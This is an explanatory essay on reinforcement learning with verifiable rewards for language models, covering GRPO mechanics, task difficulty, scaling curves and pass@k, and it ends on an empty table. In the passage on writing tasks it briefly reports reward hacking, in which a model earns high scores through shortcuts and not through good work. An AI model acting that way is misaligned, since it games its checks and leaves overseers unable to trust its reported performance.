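# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: is scaling it the shortest path to more capable language models, or are new kinds of problems needed?

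## What is RLVR, and what would count as going beyond it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with tests. The model attempts each task several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Nathan Lambert and his co-authors introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024). The method became widely known through OpenAI's o1 in the same year and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. In a December 2025 review that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage in making a language model.

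People disagree about what to do next. One view is that the quickest further gains will come from applying the present method with more computing power, tasks and subjects. The other is that the large gains will come from problems the method cannot handle, such as work that no program can mark, projects that take days, or lessons that a model could only learn after its release. To tell whether a given problem is within the method's reach, we need to know what the method requires of a problem, and that depends on how the method works.

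### From text prediction to marked answers

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and produces a full answer by repeating this step (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is called the base model. It can continue a half-written proof because its training text contained many proofs, but developers don't check whether its continuations are correct during pretraining.

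Developers then usually train the model to imitate good answers to instructions, and after that apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that score higher. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al.) keeps the rest of that set-up but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which takes the prompt and the answer and returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero if it is not.

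In *Lecture 5* of his course on the subject, Lambert uses three prompts to show the difference between judging a response and verifying it. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost requires judging how clear and complete it is. Scoring the sum of the primes below 20 requires comparing the answer with 77. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers passes if its tenth value is 55. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) adds that a program can verify whether a response follows a required format, as well as match answers and run code.

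The clearest public example of RLVR is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental counterpart to R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes training a base model without first fine-tuning it to imitate worked solutions. The model was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. During training, its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include passages in which it rechecked a step or tried another approach.

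RLVR still depends heavily on pretraining, because reinforcement learning can only encourage what the model already produces occasionally. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) describes RLVR as the year's dominant development but calls pretraining "still the required foundation for everything". Lambert notes that, according to several sources, RLVR only became workable with base models from about 2024 onwards.

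### One training step

The step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The model makes eight attempts. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and one different token early on can change the rest of the solution. The verifier extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the reference answer. If two of the eight match, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

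A raw reward of 1 is hard to interpret alone, because on an easy problem it is no achievement. Older methods dealt with this by training yet another network, the critic, to predict how well the model would do. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

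advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8) = √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

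In general, if a share p of the group is correct, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. Mroueh derives this, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) contains a short proof for a finite group. (Some versions, such as the one in *SPPO* (2026), divide by one less than the group size when they compute the standard deviation. The example then gives +1.62 and −0.54, which changes nothing of substance.) For a group of eight the formula gives:

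| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

This method strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem and strongly penalizes a lone failure on an easy one. Mroueh interprets the method similarly, as mostly reinforcing successes while the model is weak at a problem and mostly suppressing the remaining errors once the model is good at it.

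The exact numbers don't matter much, though. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, and not at all, and got similar performance from all three. All three versions subtract the group's mean, and the information comes from that comparison between attempts at the same prompt.

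In the update that follows, the standard form of GRPO gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of those tokens, then adjusts the weights to make tokens from the +1.73 attempts somewhat more probable and tokens from the −0.58 attempts somewhat less. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore gets the same +1.73 as the useful steps. The detour becomes less probable only over many attempts, if solutions that contain it fail more often than solutions that don't.

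Most versions also limit how far one update can go. Usually, an update can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most 1.2 before the limit takes effect. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that a token at 0.01 can then reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can approach 1 without reaching the limit. Unusual ideas start from low probabilities, so the limit mainly restricts them. *DAPO* raises the upper bound to 1.28 to keep the model's attempts varied.

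In practice, each training step uses many prompts. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts in total, and the length limit for each was at least 32,768 tokens.

### Why a task needs some successes and some failures

The top and bottom rows of the table, where all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, matter most for the wider argument. In both cases every attempt gets the same reward, so each reward equals the group's mean and the numerator of the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and the advantage is 0. The prompt therefore contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, and the computing power used for the eight attempts yields no information about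 which approaches work.

The signal varies smoothly between the extremes. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) rate training problems by their "learnability", p(1−p), where p is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the model solves a problem half the time and falls to zero when it always or never solves it. In the worked example, learnability is 0.1875, the square of the standard deviation.

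In *DAPO*, the share of fully solved prompts rose throughout training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch provided a training signal. The team began to discard the empty groups, those with no failures or no successes, and to keep sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. With this change, the last of five they added to plain GRPO, their model's AIME score went from 42 to 50. They added the changes one after another, so this one may not account for all eight points, but it brought the largest single gain of the five.

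If a task has a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 72% of the time (0.98 to the sixteenth power), so most of the attempts are wasted. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build training tasks for them. Several asked for a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Lambert lists a stricter filter among common practices, which is to sample each prompt in advance and keep those with pass rates of roughly 20% to 80%. The 2–3% minimum seems to be a floor below which a task may be broken, while 20–80% seems to be the range where training is efficient.

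A task is therefore useful for only part of training. It starts out too hard, becomes learnable as the model improves, and ends up too easy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. A fixed collection of tasks will eventually become too easy, so further training needs harder tasks that the model can still solve occasionally. Mroueh's result that GRPO raises the chance of success likewise assumes that the chance starts above zero.

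### Lambert's three routes

In mid-2025 Lambert set out what might come next in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a post in his newsletter. He wrote that the optimistic case for RLVR "rests entirely on RL being able to learn on ever harder tasks", and he distinguished three ways forward:

- **Scaling RL for reasoning.** Developers extend recent RLVR techniques with more data and more domains (families of tasks that share a subject and a way of scoring), without major algorithmic breakthroughs.
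- **Pushing RL to sparser domains.** Developers train models from start to finish on tasks where feedback takes hours or days to arrive, for instance in science or robotics.
- **Continual learning.** Developers update a model's weights regularly from its use, where today they finish training first and then serve a model that no longer changes.

The gap between current practice and sparse rewards is large. Lambert estimated that training at the time used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the tasks people had in mind for the next generation would take 1 million to 100 million, spread over many rounds of interaction with an environment (the tools, files or simulated software that the model can act on). He was slightly pessimistic about that route, and thought continual learning would need a scientific breakthrough whose timing nobody could plan.

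He also warned that a series of releases can look like a model learning from use. As reinforcement learning runs get longer, a company can take an intermediate version out of a run, do some finishing work on it and release it, then do the same a few months later. Customers see a model that keeps improving, but the improvement comes from the company's own training tasks, and the copy they use learns nothing from their corrections.

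In the Interconnects post, Lambert wrote that anyone who calls scaling RL the shortest path to performance gains is talking about techniques similar to today's, "not unlocking complex new domains". This seems at first to conflict with his own definition, which lists more domains as part of ordinary scaling, and it raises the question of whether a new domain can be part of ordinary scaling and also go beyond it.

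RLVR can extend to new subject matter without changing the training method. Barber and Denain describe training environments that include copies of a spreadsheet program, a holiday-rental site and a financial data terminal. The model might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region, or find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and a grader compares the result with a reference. These tasks differ from the mathematics and programming problems of 2024, but the training step is the same. The model attempts one prompt several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm compares the scores and updates the model.

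A familiar subject can also include problems that current RLVR methods don't handle. Software is RLVR's most familiar subject, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests while some reflect better engineering decisions, which the tests don't measure. Lambert also uses a software example to show what current methods will not deliver, a model trained from start to finish to make an entire code base more efficient. So the people who want "more domains" and the people who want "new problems" may agree entirely about spreadsheets. They disagree about the character of the problems, which is hard to judge from the subject matter.

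### Three ways for a problem to be new

The training step offers a better guide, because one can ask which of its parts a new problem would break.

Some problems have an **unfamiliar subject but a checkable result**, like the pivot table. RLVR can handle these without a new method, but someone has to build the environment and write tasks of suitable difficulty, which is laborious and can be expensive.

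A problem may be **impossible for a program to check reliably**. Guo and colleagues give writing as an example. They could not construct a dependable rule for scoring it, and they warn that when another model assigns the score, the model in training may find shortcuts that earn a high score without good work. This is called reward hacking, and it gets worse the longer training goes on. Attempts at such a problem may be short and take little compute, and a thousand would be easy to collect, but scoring them 0 or 1 would not reliably show which were good.

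A problem may also be **very long**. Even with a perfect verifier, it is then hard to train on a group of attempts. If one attempt takes two days, eight take sixteen machine-days, and even if they run in parallel, the weights can't be updated for two days. Each attempt then gets a single score for millions of tokens. Much shorter delays have already limited training. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor there.

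How long a task takes and how easily its result can be checked vary independently. A four-line poem is short, but no program can grade it well. A formal proof may take weeks to find, but a program can then verify it in minutes. A month of market research that ends in a recommendation is both long and hard to check, and much professional work seems to resemble it. Lambert's list does not quite capture this distinction, because his sparse-reward route is about delay and he doesn't list short, uncheckable work separately. He does discuss such work in passing, when he says he saw a much clearer path for RL back towards human preferences than into sparser, harder verifiable tasks. Two people who both say that progress needs "new kinds of problems" can therefore be asking for quite different research, such as work on longer tasks or on tasks that are harder to check.

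Continual learning differs from all three because it concerns where the tasks come from and when the weights change. A customer's request typically arrives once, with no reference answer and no set of eight parallel attempts to compare. So several parts of the training step are missing at once, even when the request is as ordinary as a spreadsheet formula.

Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that the clean division between verifiable and subjective rewards is a teaching device and that current training mixes the two, using rubrics (written lists of criteria that a grading model applies) alongside tests and answer keys. Barber and Denain also count a model with a rubric as a kind of grader. The important property of a grader is that its score stays trustworthy while a model trains hard against it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved,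 not hacked". An exact answer key comes close to meeting that standard, software tests that cover few cases may not, and some rubrics might do better than those tests.

### Two readings of "shortest path"

"Shortest path" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify the destination. It can mean the kind of training that would most improve today's models on a given budget over the coming year, or the fastest way to a distant goal, such as automating most office work.

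Lambert's phrase about performance gains in current language models fits the first reading, and so does much of the evidence that people cite for scaling. According to Karpathy's review, in a passage that Willison reproduces, RLVR offered such "high capability/$" that laboratories gave it computing power they had intended for pretraining. The models of 2025 were therefore similar in size to earlier ones but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific assessment of that name, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, the stages after pretraining. These observations about recent gains are a reason to expect the next gain from the same training, but they don't show how far that training can go.

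A hypothetical laboratory could spend a year on more checkable tasks, which would make its model noticeably better at the third of office work that programs can mark. Or it could spend the year developing reliable scoring for the other two thirds, with nothing to show until the year is over. Anyone who compared the two models at the end of the year would prefer the first. But if the other two thirds do need the new scoring method, the second plan may still automate the office sooner. Scaling RLVR would then be the shortest path if the goal is the best model after one year, but not if the goal is to automate the office.

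The two readings could still lead to the same answer. Training on checkable tasks might also improve the model at unchecked ones, in which case training on the pivot tables would help prepare it for the market research. Or better coding models might speed up the research that the other routes depend on. Lambert rejected the second possibility in the 2025 Interconnects post. He wrote that better coding systems could optimise existing models, but that a breakthrough like continual learning would take human ingenuity and open-ended research. Someone who thinks that models trained on checkable code can do a large part of such research has a reason to pursue the fastest next gain even when the goal is distant.

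## How much does more training on the same kinds of problem buy?

The case for scaling RLVR depends on longer training runs making models reliably better. In pretraining, developers can forecast the improvement because the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power. There was little comparable public evidence for reinforcement learning until October 2025, when Khatri and colleagues published experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). They call their training recipe ScaleRL.

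### A curve with a ceiling

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of those 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on the held-back problems:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

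Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain from R0 to A, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The constants describe one model trained on one set of problems, so a different model or set would need its own fit.

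For their largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training is less regular. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later measurements fell close to the curve. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, with B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909 GPU-hours.

With these values, most of the gain comes early. At 50,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 0.218. Raised to the power 1.70, that is 0.075, and 1 ÷ 1.075 is 0.93, so the model has made 93% of all the progress it will ever make in that run. Converting this into pass rates requires a starting value, which Khatri and colleagues don't state, so the table assumes 30%. The table also includes their standard run (A = 0.610, B = 1.92, Cmid = 2,542), which processed 768 attempts per step, compared with 2,048 in the largest run.

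| GPU-hours | Largest run: share of total gain | Largest run: pass rate | Standard run: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 37.2% | 54.4% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% | 60.6% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% | 60.9% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.7% | 61.0% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64.3% | 61.0% |

Only the largest run reached 100,000 GPU-hours, so the bottom row and the later entries for the standard run are extrapolations. Doubling the largest run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 1.6 percentage points, and doubling it again would add about half a point. If the true starting pass rate were anywhere from 20% to 40%, the first gain would be between 1.2 and 2.1 points. The larger batch is far behind the smaller one at 10,000 GPU-hours and overtakes it at roughly 40,000, so a developer who compared the two in a short trial would pick the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues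 warn in 2026 conference slides that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

The forecast also depends on the type of curve fitted to the data. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, in which each doubling of compute removes the same proportion of the remaining error. When the team fitted a power law to the first half of their largest run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. When they left the first 5,000 GPU-hours out of the fit, the prediction dropped to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near there.

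### What raised the ceiling

Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. Changing the rule for updating the weights raised it. CISPO, a newer rule from MiniMax, keeps the tokens that GRPO and *DAPO* drop from an update for passing their limit, and caps how much each token counts. Numerical precision also mattered, because the software that generates attempts and the software that computes the updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts training. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early comparison.

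PipelineRL, by contrast, mostly saves time. Normally, processors that finish their answers early sit idle until the slowest answer is done. PipelineRL keeps giving them new problems and sends them updated weights, even partway through an answer. Lambert says in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) that these techniques increase throughput at least fourfold.

It is not always clear whether a training choice affects the ceiling or only the speed. In one early test, removing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling, although Khatri and colleagues elsewhere list problem selection as a matter of speed. They also took the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time. Nearly all of these versions reached about the same ceiling, within the two-point margin of error that the team had estimated from three repeat runs. A single choice therefore seems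 to make little difference to the ceiling once the rest of the recipe is sound.

Scaling up the finished recipe raised its performance ceiling. Increasing the maximum answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to reach its halfway point. The larger batch raised the ceiling by the same amount. The biggest improvement came from a larger base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 specialist subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token. Its fitted ceiling was 71%, and it outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That comparison excludes pretraining, which took much more compute for Scout.

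For the smaller model, then, unlimited training beyond 100,000 GPU-hours would add less than one point, while starting from the larger model would add more than six. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found something similar in a commercial model. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's prediction error in pretraining improved its performance after reinforcement learning.

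Lambert notes that the ScaleRL study doesn't vary the data to see how the curves change, and he suspects that its problems are too easy to be a good test. His own team finds that models with 8 billion weights can learn to solve most problems of this sort just by imitating worked solutions. The study also doesn't help a developer choose a base model. It shows that a bigger one does better, but not how to split a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

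The study's closest test of varied data is a run that mixes mathematics and programming problems. The pass rate in each subject followed its own predictable curve. The ceiling for mathematics was 59.5%, compared with 61% when training on mathematics alone, a difference within the margin of error. So adding a second checkable subject did little or no harm to the first, at least for this pair.

### More problems or better-chosen ones

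Two other studies vary the data within a subject. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models on a pool of more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and mostly came from one family, Qwen2.5, which made size the main difference between them. The team measured the share of test problems that a model got wrong, L, and found that it followed a power law:

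log L = −k · log C + E

C is again compute, E is a constant for each model, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. If k is 0.1, about the size of the larger values in the charts, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the errors (10 to the power −0.1), and halving the errors takes about 1,000 times the compute.

Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage grew slowly beyond 32 billion weights. At first, the 32-billion-weight model did better than the 72-billion-weight one trained with the same amount of compute, because each of its training steps used less compute and it could take more of them. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

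A power law of this form has no ceiling, since the errors shrink towards zero as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues did find a ceiling, probably because the two teams looked at different parts of the same kind of curve. The runs that Tan and colleagues plot extend to around 10^20 arithmetic operations, which I roughly estimate one current data-center processor could complete in days. The largest ScaleRL run would have taken one processor more than eleven years. The shorter runs may have ended before the curve leveled off, and the power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to part of their own run also missed the leveling-off.

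Tan and colleagues also tested whether a model needs new problems or can keep learning from the same ones. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on a fixed number of examples and varied how many were distinct. Showing each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final result. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems at the expense of the general skill. A developer with 2,000 good problems may therefore do about as well for a while as one with 50,000. However, every subset had the same spread of difficulty, so the result may not apply to a collection that is mostly too easy.

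Difficulty is the subject of Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*. They wrote programs that generate three types of puzzle: counting numbers that meet certain conditions, answering questions about networks of points and lines, and tracking objects that move around a grid. They rated each puzzle by how many of ten existing models could solve it. They then trained a 4-billion-weight model on 100, 200 or 500 puzzles, either all easy or an even mix of easy, medium and hard, and tested it on a mixture. The figures are percentages of test puzzles solved:

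| Puzzle type and training set | Before training | 100 puzzles | 200 puzzles | 500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Networks, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Networks, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On the counting puzzles, training on 100 puzzles of mixed difficulty worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, and the team concludes that mixed difficulty can make training up to five times as efficient. That figure is uncertain, because they trained each version only once and 200 easy counting puzzles gave most of the improvement that 500 did. On the grid puzzles, 200 easy ones matched 100 mixed ones, which would make the advantage twofold. The mixed training set also resembles the test more closely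 than the easy set does.

For the network puzzles, training on the easy set worked better. Harder networks took more tokens to describe and solve, and the model often reached its 2,048-token limit before giving a readable answer, so it earned few rewards to learn from. Adding more puzzles could also make results worse, as in the row for mixed counting puzzles. The team always trained for 300 steps, so with 500 puzzles the model saw each one less often, and its score on practice problems was still rising when training ended.

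Within one subject, a developer can get further by choosing problems of suitable difficulty and allowing enough tokens and steps than by collecting more problems of the same kind, as the mechanics of the training step would suggest. But the evidence comes from tiny experiments on artificial puzzles, and Bauer and colleagues themselves doubt that the effect would be the same size in larger models.

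### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

All of these studies are small by the standards of the leading companies, which rarely publish equivalent curves for their own models. The best-known exception is a pair of charts that OpenAI released with o1 in 2024. One plots the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for inference, when the model is working on an answer. Both put compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

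The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares the slopes of the two lines. A hundredfold increase in inference raises the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%, so the reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep. The same gain therefore takes twice as many tenfold increases, and Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

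Ord's figure is a round number. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 60 points would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord also uses a later OpenAI chart, which shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training across o1 and o3. The same calculation gives about 7,400 times. Both charts suggest that a 60-point gain would take thousands of times the compute for these models on this test.

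Ord looks for the same pattern in finished models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it needs about a third as many tokens to reach a given score. GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in training. But Ord infers that increase from the pattern, so GPT-5 isn't independent evidence for it.

If returns are this poor, it may seem odd that companies kept investing. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget. Multiplying it by ten cost almost nothing at first, as this table shows, using his method and counting pretraining as 1:

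| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Total grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 |

Companies have moved down this table quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor trained its coding model with twenty times as much reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model, and post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining had. For a developer in that position, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training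 compute by more than five. Ord thought in late 2025 that a jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 might still be affordable, but that scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

Reinforcement learning also adds a cost after training. Ord argues that it helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, the one trained to reason gained a little at the same answer length and much more from answers about 30 times longer. A company pays for those longer answers every time someone uses the model, not just once as it does for training.

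### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted much of this, including the point about longer answers, but advised taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". It objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that Ord was reading slopes from only a few points. The first objection was already partly out of date, because the November 2025 version of Ord's paper included a labeled copy of the chart, which confirms that both axes cover a hundredfold range. The slopes still rest on a few points from one company's early models.

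Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope can change. On a logarithmic scale, ScaleRL's curve climbs more than twice as steeply as plain GRPO's. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the cost, and has probably improved its methods and training tasks since. If the slope doubled, a gain that took 10,000 times the compute would take only 100 times. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ScaleRL comparison used far smaller runs than OpenAI's. A steeper slope also doesn't guarantee a higher ceiling, so this objection weakens Ord's number more than his general point about diminishing returns.

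Epoch AI argues that the high cost of long answers is temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year, although it adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that drive the trend. Ord's concern still applies to anyone who wants the best available result now, because they pay before the price falls.

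### Straight lines from the companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that scores in mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training (each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points), and that Anthropic sees the same in "a wide variety of RL tasks". He compared this to the scaling of pretraining but gave no figures, and Patel had just said that no public scaling law for reinforcement learning existed.

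Other companies have published curves that support part of the claim. Microsoft AI (2026) describes training its model MAI-Thinking-1 with a system designed for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, and plots the model's progress on AIME and on hard programming problems. Meta reports that its model Muse Spark's pass rate on the training tasks grew log-linearly, as did the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Meta also reports rising accuracy on tasks it kept out of training. The Microsoft curves cover the two subjects where RLVR was already strongest, so they don't test Amodei's claim about a "wide variety" of tasks.

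Log-linear improvement is also compatible with a ceiling. In the largest ScaleRL run, the model goes from 12% to 88% of its total gain between about 3,400 and 34,000 GPU-hours, and the curve over that range is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. With the 30% starting point assumed earlier, that tenfold increase in compute adds about 26 points, and the next adds about 4. Someone who saw only the straight part couldn't tell how soon the curve would bend.

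Amodei could nonetheless be right about Anthropic's models as a series. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured apply to a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems, and a company can change both before the curve flattens. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on the same base model as Composer 2 and improved it with more training, harder tasks and more complex environments. For its next model, it is training a much larger one from scratch with ten times the total compute. Cursor doesn't say that the old base model had reached its limit, but given the ScaleRL results, a developer whose model was near its ceiling would have good reason to make the same decision.

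### How far checkable mathematics has gone

FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems with checkable answers, shows how much successive models can improve. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 research-level problems. In September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and the benchmark's owners declared it saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

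RLVR very likely contributed, since it trains models on just this sort of problem. But over those fourteen months, companies also changed the base models and how much the models reason before answering, and the set of problems itself changed. Measuring how much RLVR contributed would take an experiment that varies only the training and holds the base model and the length of answers fixed. Khatri and colleagues did this on a small scale, and for their finished recipe the ceiling moved most when they changed the base model.

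## Does RLVR teach new skills or make existing ones more reliable?

The base model may have mattered so much in the ScaleRL experiments because RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, the base model would limit what longer runs can achieve, and developers would have to get new skills from pretraining or some other method. If RLVR can also teach new skills, each round of training might bring harder tasks within reach, raising that limit.

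### Pass@k and crossing curves

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the ordinary pass rate when k = 1, but at large k it comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the task at all.

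Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each task in a test on any given attempt. After training, it solves 60% of the tasks in 90% of attempts and never solves the others.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | 4% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 47% | 60% |
| 92 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The trained model is far ahead on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve 40% of the tasks. The share it solves therefore levels off at 60%, and the base model overtakes it at 92 attempts. Someone who stopped at 16 attempts would see no sign of this.

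The figures for the trained model are averages over tasks, and the formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. Putting the model's average pass rate of 54% into the formula would give almost 100% at k = 256, because that treats every task as having a 54% pass rate.

### More reliable, but no broader

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for several open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME, and k went up to 128 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark. They also made the comparison for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

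The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

The team also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and measured it along the way. The figures are percentages:

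| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
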